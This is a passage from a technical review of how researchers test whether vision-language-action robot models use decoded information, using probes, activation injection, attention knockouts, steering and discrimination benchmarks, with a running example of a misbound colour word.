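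Even a probe that picked the cylinder every time would not show whether the information it read caused the arm to reach for it. Belinkov (2022) emphasises in the survey *Probing Classifiers* that a property can be recoverable from a network's activations without the network using it. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a related point about robots in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, where they note that a successful probe does not establish how changing the activations would change the movement. Ji and colleagues found that instructions with higher probe accuracy also tended to have higher success rates. This would be expected if the model used the information, but easily recognised objects could raise both figures without any causal link between them.

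## Testing whether the decoded information steers the choice

A probe may recover the red cube's colour from activations that have no influence on which block the arm takes. Suppose the network represents each block with two numbers. The first is +1 for red blocks and −1 for all others, and the second is +1 for cylinders and −1 for all others. The red cube is then (+1, −1) and the blue cylinder is (−1, +1). If the word "red" makes the arm take the block with the higher second number, it will take the cylinder. A probe could still decode the colour perfectly from the first number, but changing that number would not alter the choice.

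*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines observability and controllability separately. A feature of the robot's behaviour is observable at a layer if a single function recovers it from that layer's activations for every input. It is controllable if a single rule for editing those activations can set it to a chosen value for every input.

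Grant and colleagues found a gap of this kind. They describe their VLAs' behaviour as largely unaffected by the prompt, but probes on the models' late layers identified the category of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. They infer that the models' grounding is intact and that the fault lies later, in the layers that produce movement. The probes are in effect word probes, so they don't support the claim that grounding is intact. The itemised results also give a score for identifying the prompt category only for π0.5 (99.3%). For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, they give scores for identifying the task, which the image often reveals.

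To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, the experimenter has to change the activations while the agent acts.

### Removing a probe's direction

A linear probe's weights w point in one direction in the space of activations. To remove what the probe reads, the experimenter replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h − ((wᵀh − m) / ‖w‖²) w,

where m is the average of wᵀh over many recordings. The probe then gives the same answer for every input, while everything at right angles to w stays as it was. The experimenter makes this replacement at every step of an episode and records which object the arm chooses.

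If training tied "red" to cylinders, removing the colour direction should disrupt the arm's response to correctly learned colour words, but the arm should still go to the cylinder after "red". Removing the shape direction should disrupt its response to "red" but not to the other colour words. General damage to the network would affect all the words, so it would not easily explain both results.

A single removal is harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues removed the directions their probes had used to predict π0.5's movements almost perfectly (R² of 0.97 to 0.98). The arm then failed at its tasks, and they concluded that the network relies on these directions. However, they report no comparison with removing random directions, and a general failure reveals little about how the arm chooses between objects.

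An unchanged choice is also ambiguous, because the network may encode the same information in several directions. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Switching off a single feature associated with a concept had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. Either those features were unnecessary, or other features supplied the same information.

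### Injecting activations from another episode

Activation injection replaces far more of the network's state. Grant and colleagues first recorded the activations during a successful episode of task A. They then ran the agent with task B's scene and instruction, and at every time step overwrote the activations at chosen layers with those recorded at the same step of task A. In π0.5, they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions that produce the upcoming movements.

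Their "override rate" is how often the resulting movement was closer in direction to task A's than to task B's, excluding near-ties. It was 99.6% for π0.5 over 1,968 episodes and 52.1% for SmolVLA over 720. They attribute the difference to SmolVLA's design, which interleaves the layers of the backbone and the action expert.

The two figures are not directly comparable, though. SmolVLA's 52.1% averages injections into the action expert (78.6%) and the backbone (25.6%), whereas π0.5's figure covers the expert alone. Because of SmolVLA's code, the injections also overwrote only one part of each layer's output, so information from the current scene could still pass through.

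The override rate is also a lenient measure. π0.5 still scored 87.0% when the recorded steps of task A were shuffled, although an arm that makes the right movements in the wrong order is unlikely to complete the task. For X-VLA, another model in the study, the rate falls from 99.8% to 39.5% when near-ties are counted.

The experiment on π0.5 shows that the expert's last layers determine the movement, but not whether the agent had originally aimed at an object or a place. Overwriting the last layer leaves the current image almost no way to affect the movement. When Grant and colleagues also reused the random noise from which the recorded movement had started, the network output exactly that movement. They interpret the result as evidence of a "coordinate-bound motor program", a stored movement towards fixed points in the workspace, but an agent that located every object by sight each time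 would replay its recorded movements in the same way.

The same problem affects their test on a physical arm, a UR10e running π0.5. Without injection, the arm never performed the recorded task in place of the instructed one. When it was told to put a plush toy in a bowl but received activations from a block-stacking episode, it tried to stack blocks in all 26 trials. When the tasks were swapped, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials, and the other eight went wrong after it failed to grasp the soft toy. Random activations of equal size produced the recorded task in 1 of 48 trials.

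Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In 50 of 50 trials, the injected arm returned to the recorded coordinates and closed its gripper on empty air. When two blocks were swapped, it stacked them smoothly but with the colours in the wrong order, which an observer could easily mistake for a misbound colour word. Without injection, the same model reached the displaced object when told to fetch it. So the fixed coordinates came from the recording, as the researchers acknowledge, and the model ordinarily followed the object.

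An injection can reveal more if it happens early enough in the network for later layers to combine it with the current image, and if the objects move between the two episodes. For the misbound arm, the experimenter could record activations during "pick up the red block" with the blue cylinder on the left, then inject only those at the instruction tokens into a trial with a blank instruction and the cylinder on the right. If the arm goes right, it has received information about an object, and if it goes left, about a place. In Li's similar orange juice experiment with π0, the arm went to the place rather than the object.

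### Supplying the goal at the instruction tokens

In a second experiment, Grant and colleagues edited the backbone instead. They replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of function words, equal in length, so every other token kept its position. They then altered the activations at one layer to resemble those under the true instruction, and checked whether the arm completed the task.

The study tested three kinds of edit. A "patch" replaced the activations with their average under the true instruction. A "gap" added the average difference in activations between the true instruction and the filler, separately at each position. A "single direction" added the same vector, averaged over the positions, at every position. The table shows how often each model completed the chosen task. A dash means the study gives no result.

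| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| Filler, no edit | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Patch | 91% | 88% | – | – | – |
| Gap | – | 52% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
| Single direction | 75% | 0% | – | – | – |
| Random direction, equal size | 4% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Edit from another task | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

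At least one edit restored the goal in four of the five models, all except OpenVLA-OFT. In X-VLA, the edit had to cover the image tokens too, because the encoder spreads the instruction into them.

Each control rules out a different explanation. The unedited filler measures how often the arm would do the task anyway, and the random direction tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The edit from another task is the strictest control. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with any given direction, so it may barely change the activity along the directions that the network uses. The network does respond to another task's edit, but that edit carries the wrong content.

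In π0.5, the edit worked at layers 2 and 5 of the backbone, while an earlier pilot at layers 9 and 13 found no effect. Grant and colleagues conclude that the network reads the instruction in its early layers. If so, a word probe that succeeds at the instruction tokens in later layers may be decoding information that the network has already used and no longer uses there.

The action expert showed a similar contrast. At its last layer, a classifier could tell four tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy. But when Grant and colleagues injected the 20 dimensions that best separated the tasks, taken from another task, the arm mostly carried on with its original task. This is unsurprising, because no later layer remained to turn a goal into a different movement, and the other 1,004 dimensions still came from the original task.

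The edits supplied each goal in the scene where the researchers had recorded it, so every object was in its usual place. As with the injected movements, the restored "goal" could therefore be an object or a location. There was also no competing instruction, so the edits don't show that a correct goal would override a misbound word.

### Blocking attention between words, image and action

In a transformer, the design behind these models, tokens exchange information through attention. Each token takes a weighted average of values from other tokens, with weights

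softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M),

where Q and K contain the tokens' queries and keys, and d is their length. Normally M is zero wherever one token may draw on another. Setting M_ij to −∞ gives token j zero weight for token i, which cuts the direct route from j to i and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. Researchers call this an attention knockout.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) used knockouts to separate two stages in π0.5: the backbone's processing of image and instruction, and the action tokens' use of the result. The table gives success rates over 200 episodes per task group, with all layers blocked at once. For comparison, the last row repeats the rates Fang and colleagues measured when they removed the instruction altogether.

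| Blocked route in π0.5 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Text to action | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| Image to action | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between image and text | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Between image and text, and text to action | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
| None, but no instruction | 10.2% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% |

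Hiding the text from the action tokens made almost no difference on three of the four groups. Success fell on the fourth, LIBERO-Long, largely because two formatting tokens, the start marker and the line break, were hidden. When Shi and colleagues hid only the words of the instruction, success on LIBERO-Long was 86.0%.

They conclude that movement in π0.5 depends mainly on a route from vision to action, with a limited role for language. The LIBERO-Goal results suggest a different reading. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so the model could not succeed 96.5% of the time without using information from the instruction. If the action tokens had no direct access to the text, they must have received that information from the image tokens, which had taken it from the text in the first stage.

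Blocking the exchange between image and text supports this reading. It cut success on LIBERO-Goal to 11.5%, about the same as with no instruction, even though the action tokens could still attend to the words directly. In π0.5, then, the backbone appears to combine the word and the percept before the action expert uses either. Grant and colleagues' edits succeeded at layers 2 and 5, which suggests that this begins early.

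The image tokens after these early layers are therefore a promising place to probe π0.5 for the target's position. This does not apply to MolmoBot, or to OpenVLA, whose image tokens can't depend on the text. Consistent with this, hiding the prompt from OpenVLA's action tokens reduced success to zero on all four groups. But the prompt includes a fixed question around the instruction, and hiding that familiar wording may also have disrupted the model.

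Finding where the two meet doesn't show that the network has linked a word to the right object rather than to a whole task or a place. To help test a single word, the experimenter could use a narrower knockout that blocks only the exchange between "red" and the image tokens, then do the same for "the" as a control. If "red" is misbound, the arm should stop favouring the cylinder and choose as it does after an invented word. If the arm is instead following a scene default, it should keep taking the cylinder.

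### States the network never enters

Any of these interventions may put the network in a state that no image and instruction would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

Grant and colleagues measured how unusual their injected activations were using the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each difference by how much the activations normally vary in that direction. At layer 16 of π0.5's action expert, injected activations averaged a distance of 46.9 from the centre of the natural ones, compared with 18.0 for held-out natural activations. Only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones.

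They offer three replies. Random activations of the same size were at least as unusual, but gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, close to the 50% expected by chance. Under injection, the arm followed a path closer to task A than to task B. On the physical robot, only the random activations made the arm move incoherently.

These replies show that the content of the injected activations matters, but not that the network would use the same information in the same way without the injection. One would expect replaying a recorded movement to produce a coherent path.

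The random injections also show why success rates are a poor measure of steering. They reduced success from 95% to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to zero on LIBERO-Object without making the arm do anything in particular. A weak injection of another task's activations can also lower success without redirecting the agent in most episodes. When Grant and colleagues mixed one part of task A's activations with three parts of the current ones, success on the instructed task fell from 97% to 54%, but only 11% of episodes followed task A. With equal parts, 97% of episodes followed it.

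The knockouts give a clearer example of the problem. On LIBERO-Long, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to zero, but also hiding the text from the action tokens restored it to 71.5%. The second condition removed more information, so missing information can't explain the failure. The action tokens were probably using text activations computed without the image, a kind of input that never occurred in training.

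With both routes blocked, success was within 3 percentage points of the no-instruction rate on three groups and within 11 on LIBERO-Object. This agreement is reassuring because it links the artificial state to one that can be produced by simply removing the instruction. Shi and colleagues caution that a knockout tests whether a route is necessary under that particular intervention, and that the failures it causes are not equivalent to natural ones.

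### Steering the choice of object

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the agent acts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) and other early work on VLAs changed properties of the movement, such as its speed and direction. In 2026, several groups steered which object the agent chose, which is closer to what a diagnosis of misbinding needs.

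Buurmeijer and colleagues did this on a physical arm running π0.5. They first fitted a linear probe to predict which of two objects the arm would end up taking, using 50 episodes without steering. The probe computes ξ̂, its output, from the average activation over all tokens at one layer. If ξ̂ falls below a chosen limit ξ_min, the method adds

u = (ξ_min − ξ̂) w / ‖w‖²

to every token, which is the smallest change that brings the probe's output up to the limit. A corresponding formula applies to an upper limit.

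In one task, the arm had to choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender. In the other, it had to choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven. The table shows how often it took the safe object in 50 trials per method. "Value vectors" are the earlier steering method.

| Method | Banana | Glass bowl |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52% | 48% |
| Changed prompt | 40% | 62% |
| Value vectors | 64% | 94% |
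| Probe-based steering | 100% | 100% |

This is much better evidence of an influence on choice than a probe's accuracy. The arm still picked up the selected object in every trial, so the edit redirected it without visibly impairing it. But without steering, the arm's choices were almost evenly split, and a confident wrong choice could be harder to reverse. When the task was to pick up a mug of coffee by its handle, steering raised the success rate from 14% to 74%.

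Buurmeijer and colleagues do not report a control that adds a random vector of equal size. Their probe predicts which object the arm will choose, rather than an object's appearance or a word's meaning. The method adds the same vector to every token, so it can't single out the banana's image patches. It may work by supplying a general goal, much as a word would, or by favouring one side of the table. Counterbalancing the objects' positions would distinguish these two explanations.

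In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) use an autoencoder to find features without labels. Some of these features correspond to movements or meanings, and others to memorised episodes. According to Grant and colleagues, steering such features changed which object a physical arm running π0.5 chose when its prompt was empty. Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small datasets strengthened the memorised features, while larger datasets favoured more general ones. A feature that looks like "cylinder" in a model fine-tuned on a few demonstrations may represent particular episodes, so it needs testing in new arrangements. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the approach to groups of directions that act together, and also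 reports steering of the target object.

To steer the misbound arm, the experimenter could fit the probe to trials in which the arm correctly fetches the cube after "pick up the cube" and to trials in which it fetches the other blocks. Adding the cube's direction during "red" trials would then test whether the arm can still select the cube. If this makes the arm fetch the cube in every arrangement, and adding a random direction or the ball's direction does not, the network can turn the goal of fetching the cube into the right movement, and the fault probably lies in how "red" sets the goal. If steering fails, the result is less informative, because the direction may be wrong or too weak to override the effect of the word.

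## Testing whether the agent can tell the unchosen target apart

An arm that fetches the blue cylinder when told "red" may still perceive that the cube is red. Researchers can look for evidence of this inside the network with probes and steering, or in the arm's behaviour with a discrimination test. The experimenter gives the arm a task that requires choosing by colour without relying on the word "red", and records whether it can do so.

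### Why a missing preference proves little

If an agent consistently takes the same one of two objects when their positions are counterbalanced, it can tell them apart. An agent that takes both equally often may still see the difference but have no reason to act on it. Researchers who study infants and animals have the same difficulty interpreting a lack of preference, because their subjects cannot say what they see.

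Addabbo, Longhi and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic facial expressions of emotions are discriminated at birth*, showed 18 newborns two films of a woman's face side by side, one turning happy and the other disgusted. The newborns looked at the happy face for 68.6 seconds on average and at the disgusted one for 79.4 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 18 other newborns first watched one expression until their looking time had fallen by half. When then shown both expressions, they looked at the new one for 30.7 seconds and the familiar one for 22.8 (p = 0.042). Novelty gave them a reason to prefer one face, and this preference revealed that they could tell the expressions apart, which the first experiment had not detected.

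The opposite inference, from a preference to an ability, is safer, but it doesn't show which cue the ability relies on. Shirai and Imura (2016), in *Emergence of the ability to perceive dynamic events from still pictures*, write that infants with a significant preference can discriminate the stimuli "by some means". In one of their tests, 4-month-olds tended to look in the direction opposite to the one a standing man faced, possibly because of some local detail in the picture rather than his posture. Similarly, the arm's habit of taking the blue cylinder shows that it can tell the cylinder from the cube, but it could do that by shape alone.

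Santacà, Agrillo and Miletto Petrazzini (2021), in *The Challenge of Illusory Perception of Animals*, give two reasons why an animal may not choose the larger of two food portions. Either portion may be enough for it, or it may be unable to see the difference. Some researchers therefore train animals by rewarding them for choosing one stimulus, instead of relying on their spontaneous choices.

An agent with no preference between objects may still show that it sees them. The trained maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek took about 4 steps to reach an object, whereas random movement took 96. An agent that splits its choices evenly but always takes a short path has evidently located something to head for. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to measure how often a CoinRun agent would miss a coin it ignored completely. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level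 missed a visible coin less often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on them.

### Removing the favoured rival

The simplest test removes the object that the agent keeps choosing. Fang and colleagues did this with the CF-Spatial tasks from LIBERO-CF, which ask for objects that were in the background of the original tasks. They removed the original target, kept the instructions the same and called the new set CF-Focused. The table shows the share of trials in which each model touched the named object and completed the new task.

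| Model | Contact, old object present | Contact, old object removed | Completion, old object present | Completion, old object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The old object drew the arms away from the named one. Once it was gone, π0 and π0.5 could usually reach the named object, so many of their earlier failures were not caused by an inability to reach it. OpenVLA-OFT still missed the named object in about two thirds of trials. It may have been heading for where the old object had been, as it did when Zhang and colleagues swapped objects around.

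A pass does not show that the agent can distinguish the target from the rival, because the rival has been removed. The arm may take the next most attractive object. Repeating the test with an invented word would show how much of the improvement depends on the instruction.

For the misbound arm, the experimenter could replace both rivals with a single green cube, so that both objects have the same shape. If "red" then sends the arm to the red cube more often than an invented word does, the arm can act on the colour, and the word has kept some of its proper meaning. If the two words have the same effect, the result is inconclusive, because an arm for which "red" means "cylinder" would have no cylinder to choose, however well it saw the colours.

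Removing a cue can also introduce a new one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained classifiers on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a picture that is harder to classify in the bottom half. They point out that blacking out the digit may not stop a network from using the top half, because an empty area looks more like a 1 than a 0. An empty place on the table can mislead a robot in a similar way. In *LIBERO-PRO*, the arm closed its gripper where the salad dressing usually stood.

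### Asking for the target in other words

Another test keeps every object on the table and changes the instruction to "pick up the cube". If the arm takes the red cube, it can see the cube as an object, reach it and grasp it even with the cylinder present. That rules out several explanations for the original failure but does not show that the arm sees the cube's colour. The word "cube" identifies the target by shape, so an arm that saw everything in grey could pass. Asking for "the block on the right" has the same weakness.

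To test colour, the new wording has to refer to the colour without using "red", as in "the scarlet block" or "the block the colour of a tomato". The arm must also be unable to identify the block by its shape or position. A failure is much less informative than a success, since the arm may never have learned to act on the unusual wording.

### Objects that differ in one attribute

A stricter scene contains two cubes of the same size and material, one red and one green. If the arm consistently picks the same one when their positions are counterbalanced, it must be using colour. The experimenter should also vary the shades, because otherwise the arm could choose the darker cube without distinguishing the hues.

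"Pick up the red one" is a poor instruction for this test, because an arm that ties "red" to cylinders may choose at random between a red cube and a green one even if it can tell them apart. "Pick up the green one" works better because the arm already follows the word "green". Success shows that the arm can tell green from red, though it could do so by detecting only green and treating every other colour alike. The agents that used the green channel of the image to find a yellow line had a similarly narrow ability. To show that the arm can pick out red itself, the experimenter needs a signal that selects the red cube against several other colours, such as a synonym or a newly taught word.

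Fang and colleagues' physical experiment comes close to this design, since its three cans needed the same grasp and the researchers moved them between trials. π0.5 nearly always went for the named can, so it could act on differences in appearance. But Coke, Sprite and Fanta cans differ in lettering and design as well as colour, and the result does not show which of these differences π0.5 used.

### Answering with an easy action

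A robot may fail a discrimination test because the required movement is difficult. Act2Answer, the test suite that Kachaev and colleagues built, reduces this problem by making every answer the same short action, moving a cube onto one of two pictures. A typical instruction is "put the cube on the picture of sheep". Annotators removed pictures with relevant details too small for the models to see.

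The suite has 1,720 two-choice items in 12 categories. The researchers ran each item twice, swapping the positions of the two pictures between runs, for a total of 3,440 episodes. An episode counts as a success if the cube ends up within a fixed distance of the correct picture.

All the VLAs did well on colour, but their scores on shape varied, with SpatialVLA at 83% and π0 at chance. On the richer categories, the models mostly scored near chance, except for Magma, which had continued to train on images and text alongside the robot data. The table shows six of the categories and includes text-only results for the vision-language models that π0 and OpenVLA were built from.

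| Model | Colour | Shape | Emotion | Clock time | Celebrity | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, by action | 86% | 49% | 51% | 48% | 38% | 50% |
| PaliGemma, source of π0, in text | 47% | 48% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| OpenVLA, by action | 89% | 64% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Prismatic, source of OpenVLA, in text | 96% | 85% | 82% | 96% | 99% | 52% |
| Magma, by action | 89% | 81% | 72% | 77% | 94% | 51% |

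The colour scores are good evidence that these models can act on colour, although a model's view of one particular cube could still be poor.

π0's 49% on shape supports a weaker conclusion. π0 may not distinguish the shapes, or it may distinguish them but not connect the shape words to them. The test set-up may also affect the score. When Kachaev and colleagues enlarged the pictures by 40%, π0's colour score fell from 86% to 67% and OpenVLA's from 89% to 71%, though larger patches of colour should be no harder to see.

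### Separating side bias from discrimination

To decide whether a score differs from guessing, Kachaev and colleagues use an interval around 50%. With N independent two-choice trials, its half-width is

Δ = 1.96 √(0.25 / N).

An agent that guesses would score within Δ of 50% about 95% of the time. Most categories have 300 episodes, so Δ is 5.7 percentage points and a score must exceed 55.7% to count as evidence of discrimination. The celebrity category has 140 episodes, so Δ is 8.3 points. SpatialVLA's 55% on celebrities is therefore within the range expected from guessing, although Kachaev and colleagues describe it as a gain.

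For small samples, it is better to add up the exact binomial probabilities of the observed result and all more extreme ones. With 20 trials, an agent that guesses will get 15 or more right, or 5 or fewer, about 4% of the time. Addabbo and colleagues report p = 0.033 for 13 of 18 newborns looking longer at the new face, but that is the probability of exactly 13. The probability of 13 or more is 0.048, or 0.096 if an equally strong preference for the familiar face would also count.

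As with OpenVLA's response to "left" and "right", a score near 50% can hide a strong preference for one side. Let p_L be the success rate when the correct picture is on the left and p_R the rate when it is on the right. If the cube always lands on one of the pictures, the arm goes left with frequency p_L in the first case and 1 − p_R in the second. The difference between these frequencies,

D = p_L + p_R − 1,

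measures how much the arm's choice depends on which picture is where. Their average measures its preference for the left. The table applies this to four results that Kachaev and colleagues published separately for each side.

| Model and category | p_L | p_R | Goes left when correct is left | Goes left when correct is right | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA, colour | 80% | 95% | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
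| InternVLA-M1, shape | 80% | 52% | 80% | 48% | 32 points |
| InternVLA-M1, traffic signs | 87% | 20% | 87% | 80% | 7 points |
| SpatialVLA, symmetry | 90% | 0% | 90% | 100% | −10 points |

SpatialVLA clearly discriminates colours. On symmetry it went left almost every time, and the missing 10% may be cubes that landed on neither picture. Its 45% average on symmetry is close to what guessing would produce, but it comes from this nearly fixed movement, so we can't use it to tell whether the model can see symmetry.

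With 150 traffic-sign episodes per side, the standard error of D is √([p_L(1 − p_L) + p_R(1 − p_R)] / 150), or about 4.3 points. The 95% interval for D runs from about −1 to 15 points, so InternVLA-M1 may be able to tell the signs apart slightly or not at all.

Averaging over both sides stops a side bias from raising the score, but the bias can still hide the agent's ability to tell the pictures apart. An arm that goes left in 90% of trials can score at most 60%, by going left in every trial where the correct picture is on the left and in 80% of the others. The experimenter has to weaken the bias, for example by placing the pictures one behind the other, before treating a score near 50% as a failure to discriminate.

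Running each item twice also affects how wide the interval should be. Kachaev and colleagues note that the two episodes are not independent and suggest using the 150 items as N, which widens Δ to 8 points. The wider interval is appropriate for an arm that always prefers, say, the brighter picture, because it gets both versions of an item right or both wrong. An arm that always goes left gets one of the two right, so its average is always 50%, and even the narrower interval based on all 300 episodes is too wide.

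Scores reliably below 50% need separate treatment. For example, π0's 38% on celebrities is below its interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Kachaev and colleagues classify such scores as an instruction or perceptual failure, which covers both cubes that landed on neither picture and consistent choices of the wrong picture. The difference matters for diagnosing misbinding because an arm that chose the wrong picture every time would have told the two pictures apart perfectly. The experimenter should therefore count the two outcomes separately and apply the interval only to trials where the cube landed on one of the pictures.

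Comparing an agent's scores on two words requires testing the difference between the scores directly. In Shirai and Imura's first experiment, 5-month-olds looked significantly more often than chance toward where a running man was heading, and 4-month-olds did not. Yet the effect of showing a running rather than a standing man did not differ detectably between the two ages (p = 0.596). Likewise, if the arm's score for "green" is above the interval and its score for "scarlet" is inside it, the experimenter can't yet conclude that the arm handles the two words differently.

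### When the arm has to work out the answer

*RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-choice test to four and ten options and gives the robot a problem to solve as its instruction. For example, a robot might receive the question "What is 27 minus 17?" and four possible answers, each assigned to a block. It must then put the block for the correct answer in a grey zone. Other questions come from school mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned nine VLAs on demonstrations of this task and tested each model on 500 new episodes per question set, across six sets.

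They separate the grasp success rate (GSR), which counts grasps of any answer block, from the task success rate (TSR), which requires the correct one. With N options, their normalised score is

nSG = (TSR/GSR − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a correct choice in every successful grasp. On the four-choice arithmetic questions, π0.5 grasped a block in 98.0% of trials and succeeded in 32.8%. The ratio is 33.5%, so nSG is (0.335 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 11%. Guessing over the 490 grasps would normally give a ratio between 21% and 29%, so π0.5 did slightly better than chance. The table shows averages over the six question sets for five of the models.

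| Model | Grasped any block | Succeeded with the correct block | nSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.7% | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| π0 | 98.4% | 12.7% | −5.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.1% | 12.6% | −5.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3% | 11.1% | −7.2% |
| GO1 | 85.5% | 2.0% | −19.4% |

An arm that grasped a random block in every trial would succeed in 17.5% of trials on average. The models had learned to grasp but rarely used the answer to choose which block to grasp. Replacing the blocks with everyday objects made little difference. π0.5 grasped something in 96.8% of those trials and succeeded in 21.2%.

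GO1 grasped a block in 70.8% of the four-choice general-knowledge trials but succeeded in only 0.2%, whereas guessing would have given about 18%. Its negative scores probably arose because it often failed to put the correct block in the zone, which also counts as a task failure, rather than because it recognised the right answers and avoided them. An arm that picked one block more often than the others could also score below chance if that block was seldom the correct answer, although Yu and colleagues randomised the layout and the assignment of answers.

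A robot that can tell the blocks apart may still fail this benchmark. It may get the arithmetic wrong, lose track of which block stands for which answer, or know the right block and still take another. A plain instruction to fetch the green block in the same scene would help distinguish these cases.

### Questioning the backbone in text

Many VLAs retain enough of their original vision-language model to produce text, so an experimenter can show the image to the backbone and ask "What colour is the cube?" Correct answers across many cubes of different colours show that the backbone has the colour information, but not that the action layers can use it.

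Yu and colleagues trained a model called ReasoningVLA to write out its reasoning before moving. In about 90% of the arithmetic episodes where it grasped a block but failed the task, the written reasoning was correct but the arm took the wrong block. The reasoning may not have come from looking at the table, though. The training examples always matched option B to the green block, so the model could write "green block" without seeing one.

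A wrong answer is even weaker evidence, because robot training can damage a model's ability to produce text. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with PaliGemma, the model it was built from. PaliGemma scored 53.8% on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and π0.5 scored 8.2%. On questions about objects' attributes in robot scenes, PaliGemma scored 32.4% and π0.5 scored 0%. Yet π0.5 completed 96% of LIBERO-Object tasks. Its captions still contained relevant words, such as "kitchen pan", but were no longer grammatical.

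Aissi and colleagues then mixed the two models' weights. At each layer, they broke the difference between the weights into components and learned how much of each to keep. The merged model scored 48.7% on VQAv2 and 19.5% on attributes, and still completed 93.3% of LIBERO-Object tasks. So a model can control the arm well and answer questions too. But because the merger restored some of PaliGemma's own weights, the recovered answers don't prove that π0.5 itself had kept the information.

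The comparison with source models in Act2Answer has similar limits. Kachaev and colleagues asked the source models in text whether they saw the named picture and on which side. In most categories, the source models scored 20 to 40 points higher than the VLAs, which the researchers interpret as consistent with a loss during robot training. But PaliGemma scored between 47% and 53% in every category, including 47% on colour, where its descendant π0 scored 86% by action, so PaliGemma probably failed to handle the question format. Wording also affected stronger models. Qwen3-8B fell from 86% to 55% on emotion, with the same pictures, when the researchers replaced the question with "Put cube on" and the name of the picture. On counting, even the best source models scored at most 65%, so a VLA's 50% there is weak evidence of what robot training removed.

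### Retraining the output or changing the reward

If an agent has no reason to choose by colour, the experimenter can train it to do so. Quick learning suggests that the agent could already tell the colours apart, especially if most of its network stays unchanged. This inference follows Shah and colleagues' definition of capability.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that an image classifier can learn to recognise birds and still be misled by the background. They trained it to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in one version of the training set every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. The trained classifier was right only 38.4% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background, but its worst score was 94% when the background was plain grey. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, much as a VLA's backbone is pretrained on web data.

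To fix this, they retrained only the last layer on images where bird and background varied independently. The same method recovered information about the unused picture from networks trained on the images with digits on top, in some cases even when the original network had relied completely on the digit. It worked less well when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the other picture was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit. A network that ignores a cue may therefore still represent it, or may never have learned a usable representation of it.

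For the arm, the experimenter could freeze the backbone and train the output layers so that the arm fetches the red one of two cubes when given an invented word, then retrain them so that it fetches the blue one when given the same word. Using an invented word keeps this test separate from an attempt to repair "red". Most VLAs learn from demonstrations, so new demonstrations would replace a changed reward. The test scenes should contain new shapes and positions. If the arm learns both tasks quickly and performs them in these scenes, it can act on the colour difference. A second copy of the arm, trained with demonstrations that pick a cube at random in each scene, would show how well the arm can do by memorising.

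Failure is again ambiguous. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer, and that retraining on features from all layers improved results. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found with medical data that a retrained last layer can still rely on misleading cues. Retraining more of the network may solve both problems, but it also weakens the inference, because the arm may then learn to detect a difference it previously could not.

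Old preferences can also survive a change of reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to seek one kind of object and then another. It came to value the second object's shape but kept strong preferences for the first object's colour and shape. An arm that keeps reaching for the red cube after the reward has switched to the blue one may therefore see the difference between them clearly. The experimenter can check this with pairs of objects that the arm did not learn to seek in either stage of training, where the old preference has less influence.

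## Combining the results into a diagnosis

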